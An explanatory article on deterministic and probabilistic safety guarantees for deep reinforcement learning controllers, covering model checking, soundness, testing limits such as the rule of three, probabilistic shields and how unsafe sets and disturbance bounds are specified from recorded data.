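# Deterministic Safety Guarantees for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers

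## What a deterministic safety guarantee says

A deterministic safety guarantee is a proof that a controlled system never enters an unsafe state, for every permitted starting state and disturbance, with no remaining probability of failure. Control engineers have long proved such properties for hand-designed controllers, mostly in systems with simple, linear dynamics. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network to act as the controller, which makes the proofs much harder to obtain.

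In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the results and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training adjusts the program so that its actions earn more reward. The method is "deep" when a neural network with many layers picks the actions. The trained network is called the policy, and it maps the current state, or a sensor observation of it, to an action. The physical system it controls, such as an aircraft or a vehicle, is called the plant. Together, the policy and plant form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action.

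### What an average reward leaves out

Training aims to maximize expected return. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines this as the expected sum of rewards over a run, with a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. Because expected return is an average, rare disasters barely change it. If a perfect run earns 500 points, a policy that earns nothing in one run out of a million and is perfect in the rest has an average return only 0.0005 points below 500.

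König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, measured the gap on CartPole, a standard exercise in which the controller must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The reward closely matches the safety requirement, since the policy earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. They took six policies with average returns of at least 490 out of 500 and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. None of the proofs succeeded, and one reached only step 27. For two policies, they found actual runs that fail. One of these policies fails from just 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so only about one in 8,000 tests of 1,000 runs each would expose the fault. All six policies were decision trees, which are easier to analyse than neural networks, but a high average return can hide rare failures in either.

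A larger penalty for crashing helps only if the controller crashes during training, and a failure this rare may never occur there. Random testing after training can miss it too. In the experiments of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), reliably finding a single failure by random testing could take more resources than all of training.

### The guarantee as a formula

The state x of a plant is a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. At step t the policy π outputs an action u, and the plant moves to its next state:

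uₜ = π(xₜ), xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

Here f is the plant model and wₜ is the disturbance at that step, which may stand for wind, noise, delay or error in the model itself. (If the policy reads noisy sensors, its action depends on wₜ too.) Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the plant in this form and treat the disturbance as random, with a known or unknown distribution. A deterministic guarantee ignores the distribution and uses only the bounds: each wₜ lies somewhere in a disturbance set W. Let X₀ be the set of permitted starting states and U the set of unsafe states. The guarantee is then:

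for every x₀ ∈ X₀, every sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, … with each wₜ ∈ W, and every t ≥ 0: xₜ ∉ U

The guarantee holds for every sequence of disturbances from W. It therefore covers even an opponent who watches the plant and picks the worst gust at each step, because those gusts form one such sequence. By contrast, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) treats a starting state plus a disturbance sequence as one "operational scenario", drawn at random, and aims for a statistical guarantee over such scenarios.

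The claim is also narrow. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the disturbance set W and the modelling assumptions together define an operating domain, the conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold. The proof does not cover a gust stronger than any in W. The paper uses the same kind of disturbance set and assumptions to find the states from which at least one policy can keep the plant safe against all disturbances in the set. A guarantee for a trained controller, however, concerns only that controller's policy, and a skilled pilot might recover from a state in which the trained network crashes.

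Some proofs cover only a fixed number of steps n, with t ≤ n in place of t ≥ 0. A claim based on such a proof should state n. All six CartPole policies pass when n = 10, the horizon of an earlier verification study, but none has a proof for n = 200.

The requirement that the state stay out of U is the simplest kind of safety property. Goodall and colleagues define a safety property as one whose every violation shows up within a finite stretch of the run, a "bad prefix" that no later behaviour can repair. In their example, a small Pac-Man game, "never touch the ghost" is a safety property because a single touch violates it permanently. "Eventually eat the food" is not, because the player may still eat the food after any finite stretch without doing so.

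The formula above covers whole runs of the closed loop, but many verification tools check less than that. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise checks, which examine a single decision, from multi-step checks, which follow the policy and plant through time. A step-wise check might prove that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never selects "forward" for any sensor noise within a bound, but the robot could still turn left into a wall two steps later. All but one of the formal methods in the survey's catalogue (those that aim at proof rather than a probability) are step-wise. A policy described as "formally verified" may therefore have a much weaker guarantee than the formula expresses.

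### Three uses of the word "deterministic"

A policy is deterministic if it always outputs the same action in the same state. A plant is deterministic if the current state and action determine the next state, with no disturbance. A guarantee is deterministic if it allows no probability of failure.

A deterministic policy and a deterministic plant model do not by themselves provide a deterministic safety guarantee. The CartPole policy and its plant model are both deterministic, so nothing in the closed loop is random once a run begins, but the policy has no guarantee because it fails from 12 of 100 million starting states.

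The guarantee also doesn't require the plant or the policy to be deterministic. The disturbance set already allows for a plant that behaves differently from one run to the next. If the policy is randomised, meaning that it draws its action from a probability distribution, the proof must cover every action it might draw in state xₜ instead of the single action π(xₜ). Goodall and colleagues give a construction for finite systems. It finds the states from which some choice of actions avoids all violations, then deletes every action that could lead out of that set. Any policy that picks among the remaining actions is safe, even if it picks at random. Covering every possible action is demanding in practice, because many training algorithms draw actions from a bell curve, which gives some probability to every action in the available range. A proof about such a policy has to cover the whole range.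 Engineers often switch the randomness off after training and use the most likely action instead, in which case the proof must be about the policy without randomness.

Brunke and colleagues treat a constraint that holds with probability 1 as identical to a hard constraint. In a finite model this is right for safety properties, because any violation takes finitely many steps and each step has a probability above zero. In a continuous plant, however, a constraint can hold with probability 1 and still be violated by some disturbance in W. For example, a gust of exactly one particular strength has probability zero under most wind models, but a deterministic guarantee must cover it because it belongs to W.

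### Soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees

Safe reinforcement learning considers safety as well as reward, but most of its methods offer no proof of safety. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies these methods by the strength of their safety guarantees.

Methods with soft constraints include safety in the training objective, for instance as a penalty or a limit on expected cost. Their advantage is that they don't need an explicit model of the plant. The policy usually becomes safer with training, but it has no formal assurance of safety and may behave unsafely during training. Goodall and colleagues note that a cost limit constrains only the expected cost, so individual runs can still violate the safety requirement. If the cost is discounted, a policy can satisfy the limit by delaying its violations far into the future.

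Probabilistic guarantees bound the chance of a violation, but they differ in what the bound covers. Brunke and colleagues require each constraint to hold with at least a given probability at each step, while *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes keeping the whole run inside the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. The same probability is a much stronger guarantee when it covers the whole run, because small risks at each step add up over a long run. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods especially where nobody can put firm bounds on measurement errors, modelling errors and disturbances.

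Hard guarantees require the constraint to hold at every step. They depend on a conformant plant model, meaning one that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and Krasowski and colleagues state that their provably safe methods do not apply without one. They also reserve the term "provably safe" for methods that keep the agent safe both during and after training, which excludes work that verifies a finished policy. A proof about a finished policy can be just as strong during operation, but it does not protect the machine on which the policy learned.

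### Model checking on five states

The formula in its general form ranges over infinitely many states and disturbance sequences. For a system with finitely many states, a computer can check whether it holds by exhaustive search. Computer scientists developed this method, called model checking, in the early 1980s and have applied it mostly to hardware designs.

For example, suppose a small vehicle patrols in front of a wall. It has four states in which it is either far from the wall or near it, and either slow or fast, and a fifth state for a collision. The air is either calm or gusting towards the wall. The policy is fixed, so each state has one action and at most two successors, one for calm air and one for a gust.

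| State | Action | Next state, calm | Next state, gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far, slow | Accelerate | Far, fast | Far, fast |
| Far, fast | Brake | Far, slow | Near, slow |
| Near, slow | Reverse | Far, slow | Near, slow |
| Near, fast | Brake | Near, slow | Collision |
| Collision | None | Collision | Collision |

Suppose the vehicle always starts in the state "far, slow". The checker begins with that state and repeatedly adds every successor of the states it already has. The first pass adds "far, fast", the second adds "near, slow", and the third adds nothing, so the search stops. The vehicle can reach only these three states, and collision is not among them. The property therefore holds for runs of any length and any pattern of gusts, although the checker made only three passes. The three states form an invariant set, which means that once the closed loop is in the set, it never leaves.

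The search must end, because each pass either adds a state or is the last. If it reaches an unsafe state, the checker can trace the steps back and print the path as a counterexample. If the vehicle is allowed to start near and fast, the counterexample is a single step in which a gust arrives and the vehicle hits the wall.

If the disturbance set also includes a gust strong enough to overcome the brakes, "far, fast" can lead to "near, fast", and the original starting state has a three-step path to collision. If such gusts are one in a million, the average reward hardly changes. The verdict still changes from safe to unsafe, because model checking tests only whether a path to collision exists.

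Some properties depend on history, such as "after a warning, the next action must be to brake". For these, Goodall and colleagues attach a small monitor that records the relevant part of the past. Each state of the combined system pairs a plant state with a monitor state, and the check is again whether the search reaches a bad state.

### Sound and complete

A method is sound if it never reports "safe" when what it analyses is unsafe. It is complete if it reports "safe" whenever what it analyses is safe. The exhaustive search is both sound and complete for the five-state system.

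Simulation in calm air is not sound. When the simulated vehicle starts near and fast, it brakes, reverses and carries on patrolling, so the simulation never shows the collision. Merging the two fast states into one and keeping all the transitions of both has the opposite fault. The merged system is an over-approximation, meaning it has every behaviour of the original and some extra ones, so a check on it is sound. But it contains a path from "far, slow" through "fast" to collision, which the real vehicle cannot follow from its permitted start. The method is incomplete because the checker raises a false alarm about this path.

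A guarantee requires soundness. Incompleteness can waste time and lead to missed opportunities, but it doesn't invalidate a guarantee. Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a method that always answered "unsafe" would be sound. The verifier of König and colleagues is sound and incomplete, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, while an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. False alarms were rare on their other benchmark, in which a car must climb out of a valley within 200 steps: 98.6 per cent of the starting regions that the verifier could not prove safe contained a run that fails. On CartPole, the verifier often ran out of memory before it reached step 200. The verdict should then be "unknown", which gives no more of a guarantee than "unsafe" does.

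Soundness is always relative to the thing under analysis. The plant of a trained controller usually has a continuous state, so the checker works on a finite abstraction, in which each state stands for a whole region of real ones. A guarantee about the machine itself needs every link in this chain:

- **Property:** U contains every state that people need the machine to avoid.
- **Plant model:** f and W cover everything the plant can do in the operating domain.
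- **Abstraction:** the finite model contains every behaviour of the plant model.
- **Network analysis:** the computed bounds contain every action the policy can output.
- **Checking software:** the program carries out the search correctly.
- **Running machine:** the deployed system matches what the proof assumed.

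## Choosing between a deterministic and a probabilistic guarantee

A deterministic guarantee needs a disturbance set W that contains every disturbance that will act on the plant, yet is small enough that the controller can keep the plant safe under all of them. For some plants, no such set exists. Engineers can instead try to bound the probability of failure, through testing or probabilistic model checking.

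### Noise without a bound

Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which gives some probability to disturbances of any size. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give a small example of what follows. The state is a single number x, and the next state is the controller's action u plus a noise term d with a standard deviation of 1:

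xₜ₊₁ = uₜ + dₜ

The state is safe while it lies between −1 and 1. Even with the best control choice, u = 0 at every step, the noise pushes the state out of this range with a probability of about 0.32 per step. The chance of staying in that range for ten steps is therefore about 2 per cent.

*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson et al., 2023) explains that a plant with unbounded noise on its state eventually leaves any bounded safe set with probability 1, because some disturbance will be large enough to force it out in a single step. Weaker noise delays this failure but does not prevent it.

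*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) included a theorem that a controller meeting a certain condition keeps a noisy plant safe for all time with probability 1. Five other papers had used the theorem before *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023) refuted it with a simple counterexample. Researchers now more often bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps, the approach *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) recommends for Gaussian noise.

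A deterministic guarantee is sometimes possible even when the noise is unbounded. If the noise affects only a sensor reading, it can change the policy's action, but the motor's limits still bound the action's effect. A proof that covers every action the policy could output therefore covers every value of the noise.

### Cutting the noise off at a bound

A common remedy is to pick a bound, such as five standard deviations, and let W contain only the noise within it. The proof for this W can be perfectly sound. The remaining probability of failure has moved into the assumption that the noise stays inside W. If q is the probability that the noise leaves W at any one step, then over N steps:

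probability of failure ≤ N × q

The inequality holds because a failure requires at least one disturbance from outside W. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. If W covers Gaussian noise out to five standard deviations, q is about 6 in 10 million, so the noise leaves W roughly once every two days. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion hours, W would have to extend to about 7.6 standard deviations, and the controller may not stay safe under disturbances that large. The calculation also assumes that the Gaussian distribution is accurate for events so rare that nobody has data on them.

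Enlarging W has a price even when a proof succeeds, since a controller built for the worst case behaves cautiously all the time. Cosner and colleagues use the distribution of the noise to avoid some of this caution. Let h be a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, which becomes negative when the plant is unsafe. Suppose that h starts at 5 and does not shrink on average. In one step the noise can take at most 1 off its expected value, and the standard deviation is 0.1. In the worst case h loses 1 at every step, so a deterministic proof covers only five steps. Their method instead applies Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a random process can drift when both its largest jump and its variance are bounded. For K steps, with λ the starting margin divided by the largest drop and v equal to K times the variance divided by the square of the largest drop, the bound is:

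probability of failure ≤ (v / (λ + v))^(λ + v) × e^λ

Here λ = 5 and, for 100 steps, v = 1, so the probability of failure is at most (1/6)⁶ × e⁵, or about 0.3 per cent. An older method based on Ville's inequality gives an upper bound of 50 per cent for the same plant if the margin cannot exceed 10.

### How much failure-free testing can show

Testing requires no bound on the noise and no formula for the plant. Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability p. All n trials then succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure:

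(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of n trials would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and warns surgeons against calling a technique safe merely because no patient has yet come to harm.

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights while avoiding a car and a pedestrian. They first used model checking to find the actions from which the car could still avoid a collision and complete the turn with a probability above 0.9999, then restricted the policy to those actions. The restricted policy had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, while an unrestricted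 policy collided in 0.96 per cent of them. By the rule of three, 10,000 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably at most 3 in 10,000, which is three times what the threshold allows. Confirming that the policy meets the threshold would take about 30,000 runs without a collision.

Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions. They intend their guarantee to come from the model check, which assumes a known model of how the other car and the pedestrian behave. The check also uses a grid with points 2 metres apart and interpolates between them. They suggest a stricter threshold to compensate for the interpolation error, but give no figure for it.

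Life-critical systems need far more testing. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, gives the classic form of this argument. It calculates how long a tester would expect to wait for the first failure under a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The wait is over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

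One way they considered to shorten the wait is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For a neural network, the trend is doubtful because retraining can change its behaviour on all inputs at once.

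The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But they may share a weakness that makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, and a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently.

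Later work has softened the conclusion only slightly. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

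Fast simulation can supply the test hours, but the resulting failure rate is for the simulator, under the distribution of conditions that somebody programmed into it. If 10,000 simulators each run a thousand times faster than real time, they cover 3 billion hours in under two weeks. Butler and Finelli themselves accept that very fast tests of a slow system can reach such rates. An error in the programmed distribution affects all 3 billion hours, and running more of them does not reduce it.

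### Bounding the probability by model checking

Probabilistic model checking calculates a failure probability from a model, so its bound does not depend on the number of trials. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, a method for trained networks that choose from a finite list of actions. The method assumes a known plant model without noise, and the randomness comes from faults in carrying out the actions. In the paper's experiments, each action has a 20 per cent chance of running twice.

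MOSAIC builds a finite abstraction in which each state is a box, meaning a range of values for every variable. It proceeds as follows:

1. Split the current box into parts in which the network provably chooses the same action throughout.
2. For each part and each possible fault, calculate a new box that contains every state the plant could reach.
3. Label each transition with the probability of the fault.
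4. Repeat for the new boxes until the time limit, or until a box touches an unsafe state. Such a box counts as a failure.

The result is a Markov decision process, a model in which each step combines a free choice with a random outcome. The free choice is between the parts of a box, because the abstraction does not record where in the box the real state lies. The checker always takes the worst choice. If P(s, k) is the largest probability of failure within k steps from box s, then P is 1 for a failed box, 0 for any other box when k = 0, and otherwise:

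P(s, k) = the maximum, over the parts of s, of the average of P(s′, k − 1)

The average weights each successor box s′ by the probability of the fault that leads to it. Bacci and Parker's main theorem is that the real failure probability from any state in the box is at most P(s, k). This holds because the real state lies in one of the parts at each step, and the maximum is at least as high as that part's value.

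For example, suppose a box in front of a wall contains some states where the network brakes and others where it accelerates. Braking twice is harmless, but accelerating twice hits the wall. With one step to go, the checker assigns the whole box a failure probability of 0.2, although the true value is 0 wherever the network brakes. Splitting the starting box between the braking and accelerating states gives 0 for the braking side and 0.2 for the accelerating side. MOSAIC refines its abstraction by splitting starting boxes whose bounds are too high.

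Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum and on CartPole over seven steps. The pendulum abstraction had about 225,000 states after 50 rounds of refinement. Building and solving the models took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for CartPole. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was exactly zero. In a finite model, a zero bound means that no path leads to failure. The bound is therefore also a deterministic guarantee for those seven steps, under every pattern of faults in the model.

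*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) presents a successor method for policies that choose their actions at random. The action probabilities of such a policy can vary within a box. For example, the network might accelerate with a probability of 0.03 at one corner and 0.10 at another. The abstraction therefore labels each transition with an interval, here from 0.03 to 0.10, which makes it an interval Markov decision process. The checker now maximises over both the parts of the box and the probabilities inside the intervals, and the corresponding theorem again gives an upper bound on the real failure probability. If the intervals are too wide for a useful result, the method splits the box further. It can also use octagons and other shapes that fit the reachable states more closely than boxes.

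The table gives the range of bounds that Bacci and Parker obtained with different shapes and settings.

| Benchmark | Steps | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 0.62 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The spread within a row comes from the abstraction and does not measure how dangerous the policy is. For the ball with a wide range of starting states, the method proved a failure probability of zero with octagons but gave 0.63 with boxes. The short horizons are a more serious limit. They were mostly the longest that the method could handle in three hours, and seven steps cover less than a second for a cruise controller that acts ten times a second.

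The bounds are also stronger than a test result in that they hold for the worst starting state in the region, whereas a test estimates an average over randomly chosen starts.

### Guarantees from samples when the dynamics are unknown

Both of Bacci and Parker's methods need a plant model. Without one, engineers can run the policy many times and calculate a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. This gives a bound ε on the failure probability and a small probability δ that the bound is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. The rule of three is a simple case, with ε = 3/n and δ = 0.05 after n runs without a failure.

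In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use 1,000 sampled runs to fit two boundaries, one strict and one generous, around the states from which the policy seems safe. The boundaries yield a lower and an upper bound on the probability of violating the safety requirement, with δ = 0.001. They then retrain the policy from starting states that tend to lead into the region between the boundaries. Retraining narrowed the range from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15 on CartPole.

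These are informative measurements of policies that still fail often. They rest on the assumption that runs sampled in training have the same distribution as runs in deployment. A new road surface or a worn motor is enough to break this assumption, which Prashant and Easwaran call trivial. They also assume that every starting state is safe.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn a model from samples instead. For each state and action, they sample the next state up to 20,000 times and calculate an interval for the probability of each transition. They then build a shield, a run-time component that blocks or replaces actions not known to be safe. The shield is designed to be safe for every combination of probabilities inside the intervals. They prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the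 shield permits keeps the probability of a violation below the chosen limit. In their experiments, the intervals are all correct with 95 per cent confidence. Shields built from single best estimates of the probabilities often missed the safety target when there were few samples.

The method requires a finite set of safety-relevant states and either a simulator or earlier data to sample from. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. If 20,000 samples never show a step into a collision, the probability of that step could still be about 3 in 20,000. They can rule the step out with high confidence only by assuming that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Samples alone therefore cannot support a deterministic guarantee, which claims that certain transitions never happen. The same problem affects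 abstractions learned from data.

### Shields that allow some risk

A deterministic shield blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state, however small the chance. In a noisy environment, this may leave few actions or none. A probabilistic shield permits some risk, but limiting the total risk is harder than it looks.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that many earlier shields judge each action separately and so do not guarantee any limit on the risk over a whole run. The rule that Bouton and colleagues used at the intersection has this weakness because it tests each action on the assumption that the car will behave as safely as possible afterwards. If the car takes ten risky actions in a row, each with a 0.00009 chance of a collision, every action passes the 0.9999 test, but the total risk is about 0.0009, nine times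 the 0.0001 limit.

Heck and colleagues also prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which every shield that enforces the limit interferes with some policy that already meets it. In their example, a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but under a policy that takes it in both, the agent is certain to die. The shield has information only about the room the agent has entered, not about what the policy would have done in the other. It must therefore block the fatal action in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that takes the fatal action only there. This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because the fatal action is then forbidden in each room regardless of what the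 policy does in the other.

They offer several compromises, all of which require a known model. A pessimistic shield treats unexplored branches as the worst case. It enforces the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only what a deterministic shield would. An optimistic shield treats those branches as the best case, so it blocks little but gives a weaker guarantee. A third kind starts strict and permits more after each run, provided a check confirms that the total stays within the limit. It is safe and much less restrictive, but it may need a large record of past decisions.

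### The case for each kind

Suppose that, under the faults in MOSAIC, a controller crashes only if its action runs twice at seven steps in a row. If the faults are independent, with a probability of 0.2 each, this happens about once in 80,000 seven-step runs. A deterministic check reports "unsafe" both for this controller and for one that crashes after a single fault, while a probabilistic check distinguishes them. Where the noise is unbounded or some risk is unavoidable, a probabilistic check may be the only kind that gives a useful answer. Bouton and colleagues make this case for city driving, where a hard constraint can leave the car with no permitted action.

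If the faults have a common cause, such as a worn relay that sticks for several seconds at a time, seven in a row may be almost as likely as one, in which case the figure of one in 80,000 is wrong by a factor of thousands. A deterministic guarantee still holds if it covers every pattern of faults. The same is true of a guarantee that covers gusts clustered in a storm or disturbances chosen by an attacker. Random sampling may never produce such sequences, and a probabilistic model that treats disturbances as independent greatly underestimates their probability.

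However, a deterministic guarantee requires a justification for W, which may itself depend on statistics. If the only evidence for a wind limit is that no recorded gust has exceeded it, the rule of three applies, and n hours of recordings cannot support a claim that such gusts occur less often than 3/n per hour. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that no experiment can confirm formal verification's advantage over other methods at such low failure rates. A bound from physics or from the machine's construction has stronger support. For example, a steering rack has a mechanical stop, a motor has a maximum torque, and a sensor's output has a fixed range.

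Many plants have disturbances of both types, and one claim can treat them differently. The proof covers every fault pattern and every gust up to a stated strength, without using probabilities. A separate estimate, with its own evidence, bounds how often the wind exceeds that strength. By the N × q inequality, this estimate also limits the overall failure rate. If better wind data arrive, engineers can revise the estimate without repeating the proof.

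## Specifying the property, the plant model and its limits

A proof takes the unsafe set U, the starting set X₀, the equations f and the disturbance set W as given. People have to specify these, and no verifier can check whether they match the real system. If U omits a kind of crash, or W omits a delay, the machine can still crash even if the proof is correct.

### The unsafe set

Defining the unsafe set usually begins with a sentence such as "the car must not hit anyone". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes two languages for making such sentences exact. Linear temporal logic combines true-or-false facts about a state with operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). Signal temporal logic uses inequalities on measured quantities and adds time limits, so "stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian for 10 seconds"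 becomes □[0,10] (distance ≥ 1). It also gives each run a margin, which in this example is 0.3 metres if the closest approach is 1.3 metres.

A formula can be precise and still fail to express the intended property. In an example from the survey, a robot must never enter a conference room while people are using it, and the printed formula is □C_busy ⇒ ¬C. By the usual convention, □ applies only to the symbol directly after it. The formula then means "if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the start", so a robot that enters a meeting later still satisfies it. The correct formula needs brackets and is written □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C). Engineers can catch such mistakes by writing out a few acceptable and unacceptable runs and checking that the formula allows only the acceptable ones.

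A more serious mistake is to use a check on a single network decision as a proxy for the safety property. If a policy known to crash passes the check, the checked property does not rule out collisions.

U can also be too small. Suppose it contains only the states in which a car overlaps a pedestrian. At 100 km/h, a car whose controller acts every 0.1 seconds moves 2.8 metres between steps, so it could pass through the pedestrian without any state xₜ lying in U. Enlarging U by the distance travelled in one step ensures that at least one xₜ lies in U whenever this happens.

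### The starting set and the operating domain

X₀ should contain every state in which the controller may take over, but some of those states may already be hopeless. Take a car at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) whose only option is to brake. If the brakes respond after 0.14 seconds and then slow the car by 8 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is:

27.8 × 0.14 + 27.8² / (2 × 8) ≈ 52 metres

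If X₀ includes a start at this speed 40 metres from a stationary obstacle, no policy can satisfy the safety property. Engineers can remove such states from X₀, but something else must then keep the car out of them, such as a lower speed limit where the view is short. X₀ can also be too small to cover real use, which engineers can detect by finding logs where a driver switched the controller on from a state outside X₀.

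The operating domain also covers conditions around the plant, such as weather and terrain. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues specify this domain for drone missions by setting limits on altitude, obstacles and no-fly zones. A solver searches within those limits for an arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones, and a flight, that together violate the mission's requirements. If none exists, their simplified model of the drone meets the requirements in every arrangement within the limits, but the result does not cover arrangements outside them.

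A limit is useful only if someone can tell when the plant crosses it. "Light rain" is too vague to check. A minimum road friction is precise, but friction is hard to estimate until the car brakes or slips. Designers therefore prefer limits on quantities the machine can monitor during operation.

The limits of a model's valid domain sometimes go unnoticed. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns a model of its surroundings and finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered forklift traffic there. Delgrange proposes marking the route as uncertified.

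### Motion, errors, delay and other people

The remaining choices describe how the plant and its surroundings may behave.

| What to fix | Common choices | Sign that the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | Geometry of motion only; full forces; a network fitted to data | Prediction errors lean in one direction instead of scattering around zero |
| Disturbance | One constant bound; a bound that varies with speed or place | A recorded step that no disturbance in W can reproduce |
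| Sensor error | A constant bound; a bound that grows with distance; missing readings | Two sensors disagree by more than their bounds allow |
| Actuation delay | None; a fixed delay; any delay within a range | The plant keeps responding later than the model after a command |
| Behaviour of others | Constant speed; obedience to traffic rules; any physically possible motion | People leave the predicted region, or the region fills the whole road |

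Modellers may be tempted to leave out delay because it makes the model larger. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) model a car brake on a test bench in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The 0.14-second delay above comes from their hydraulic unit, and a car at 100 km/h travels 3.9 metres in that time. To represent the delay, their model stores the last nine pressures instead of one. Together with the friction, that makes ten state variables instead of two. On a grid with ten cells per variable, the eight extra variables multiply the number of cells by 100 million.

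No comparable equations describe how other people behave. A pedestrian who can run at 3 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 9 metres of their starting point after three seconds, which covers the full width of most streets. A proof that allows for every position in that range may leave the car unable to move. If the proof instead assumes that pedestrians cross only at crossings, the car can drive, but the guarantee does not cover anyone who steps out elsewhere.

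### Fitting the disturbance set to recordings

Engineers rarely know W in advance, so they often estimate it from recorded behaviour. For example, *Staying on Spec* (2026), which includes a maritime case study, derives the disturbance set from real-world experiments and chooses the starting set from the operating conditions of interest.

A model is conformant if it can produce everything that the plant can do. To test this, engineers give the model the same starting state and inputs as a recorded run and calculate the range of outputs it allows at each step. If the recording leaves that range, they enlarge W until it fits. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, do this for all the recordings at once. In the simplest version, each uncertain term wᵢ in the model has a bound αᵢ, so that |wᵢ| ≤ αᵢ. A linear program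 then solves:

minimise γ₁α₁ + γ₂α₂ + … subject to every recorded run fitting the model

The weight γᵢ measures how much αᵢ widens the predicted outputs. Without the minimisation, very large bounds would fit any recording and make the model useless.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recorded eight stops from 100 km/h on the brake bench, at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded surfaces. They fitted W to six of the runs, and the other two also stayed inside the predicted range. They then doubled one setting of the pressure controller, and the next run left the range between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. Refitting raised one bound on the pressure from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73.

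A recording of the plant can fit the model in several senses. The weakest is reachset conformance, in which each recorded output lies in the model's range for that step. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this relation, defined over test cases with given inputs, as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from model to plant. But a policy chooses the plant's inputs in response to what has just happened, and safety properties may then not transfer even if the model is reachset conformant.

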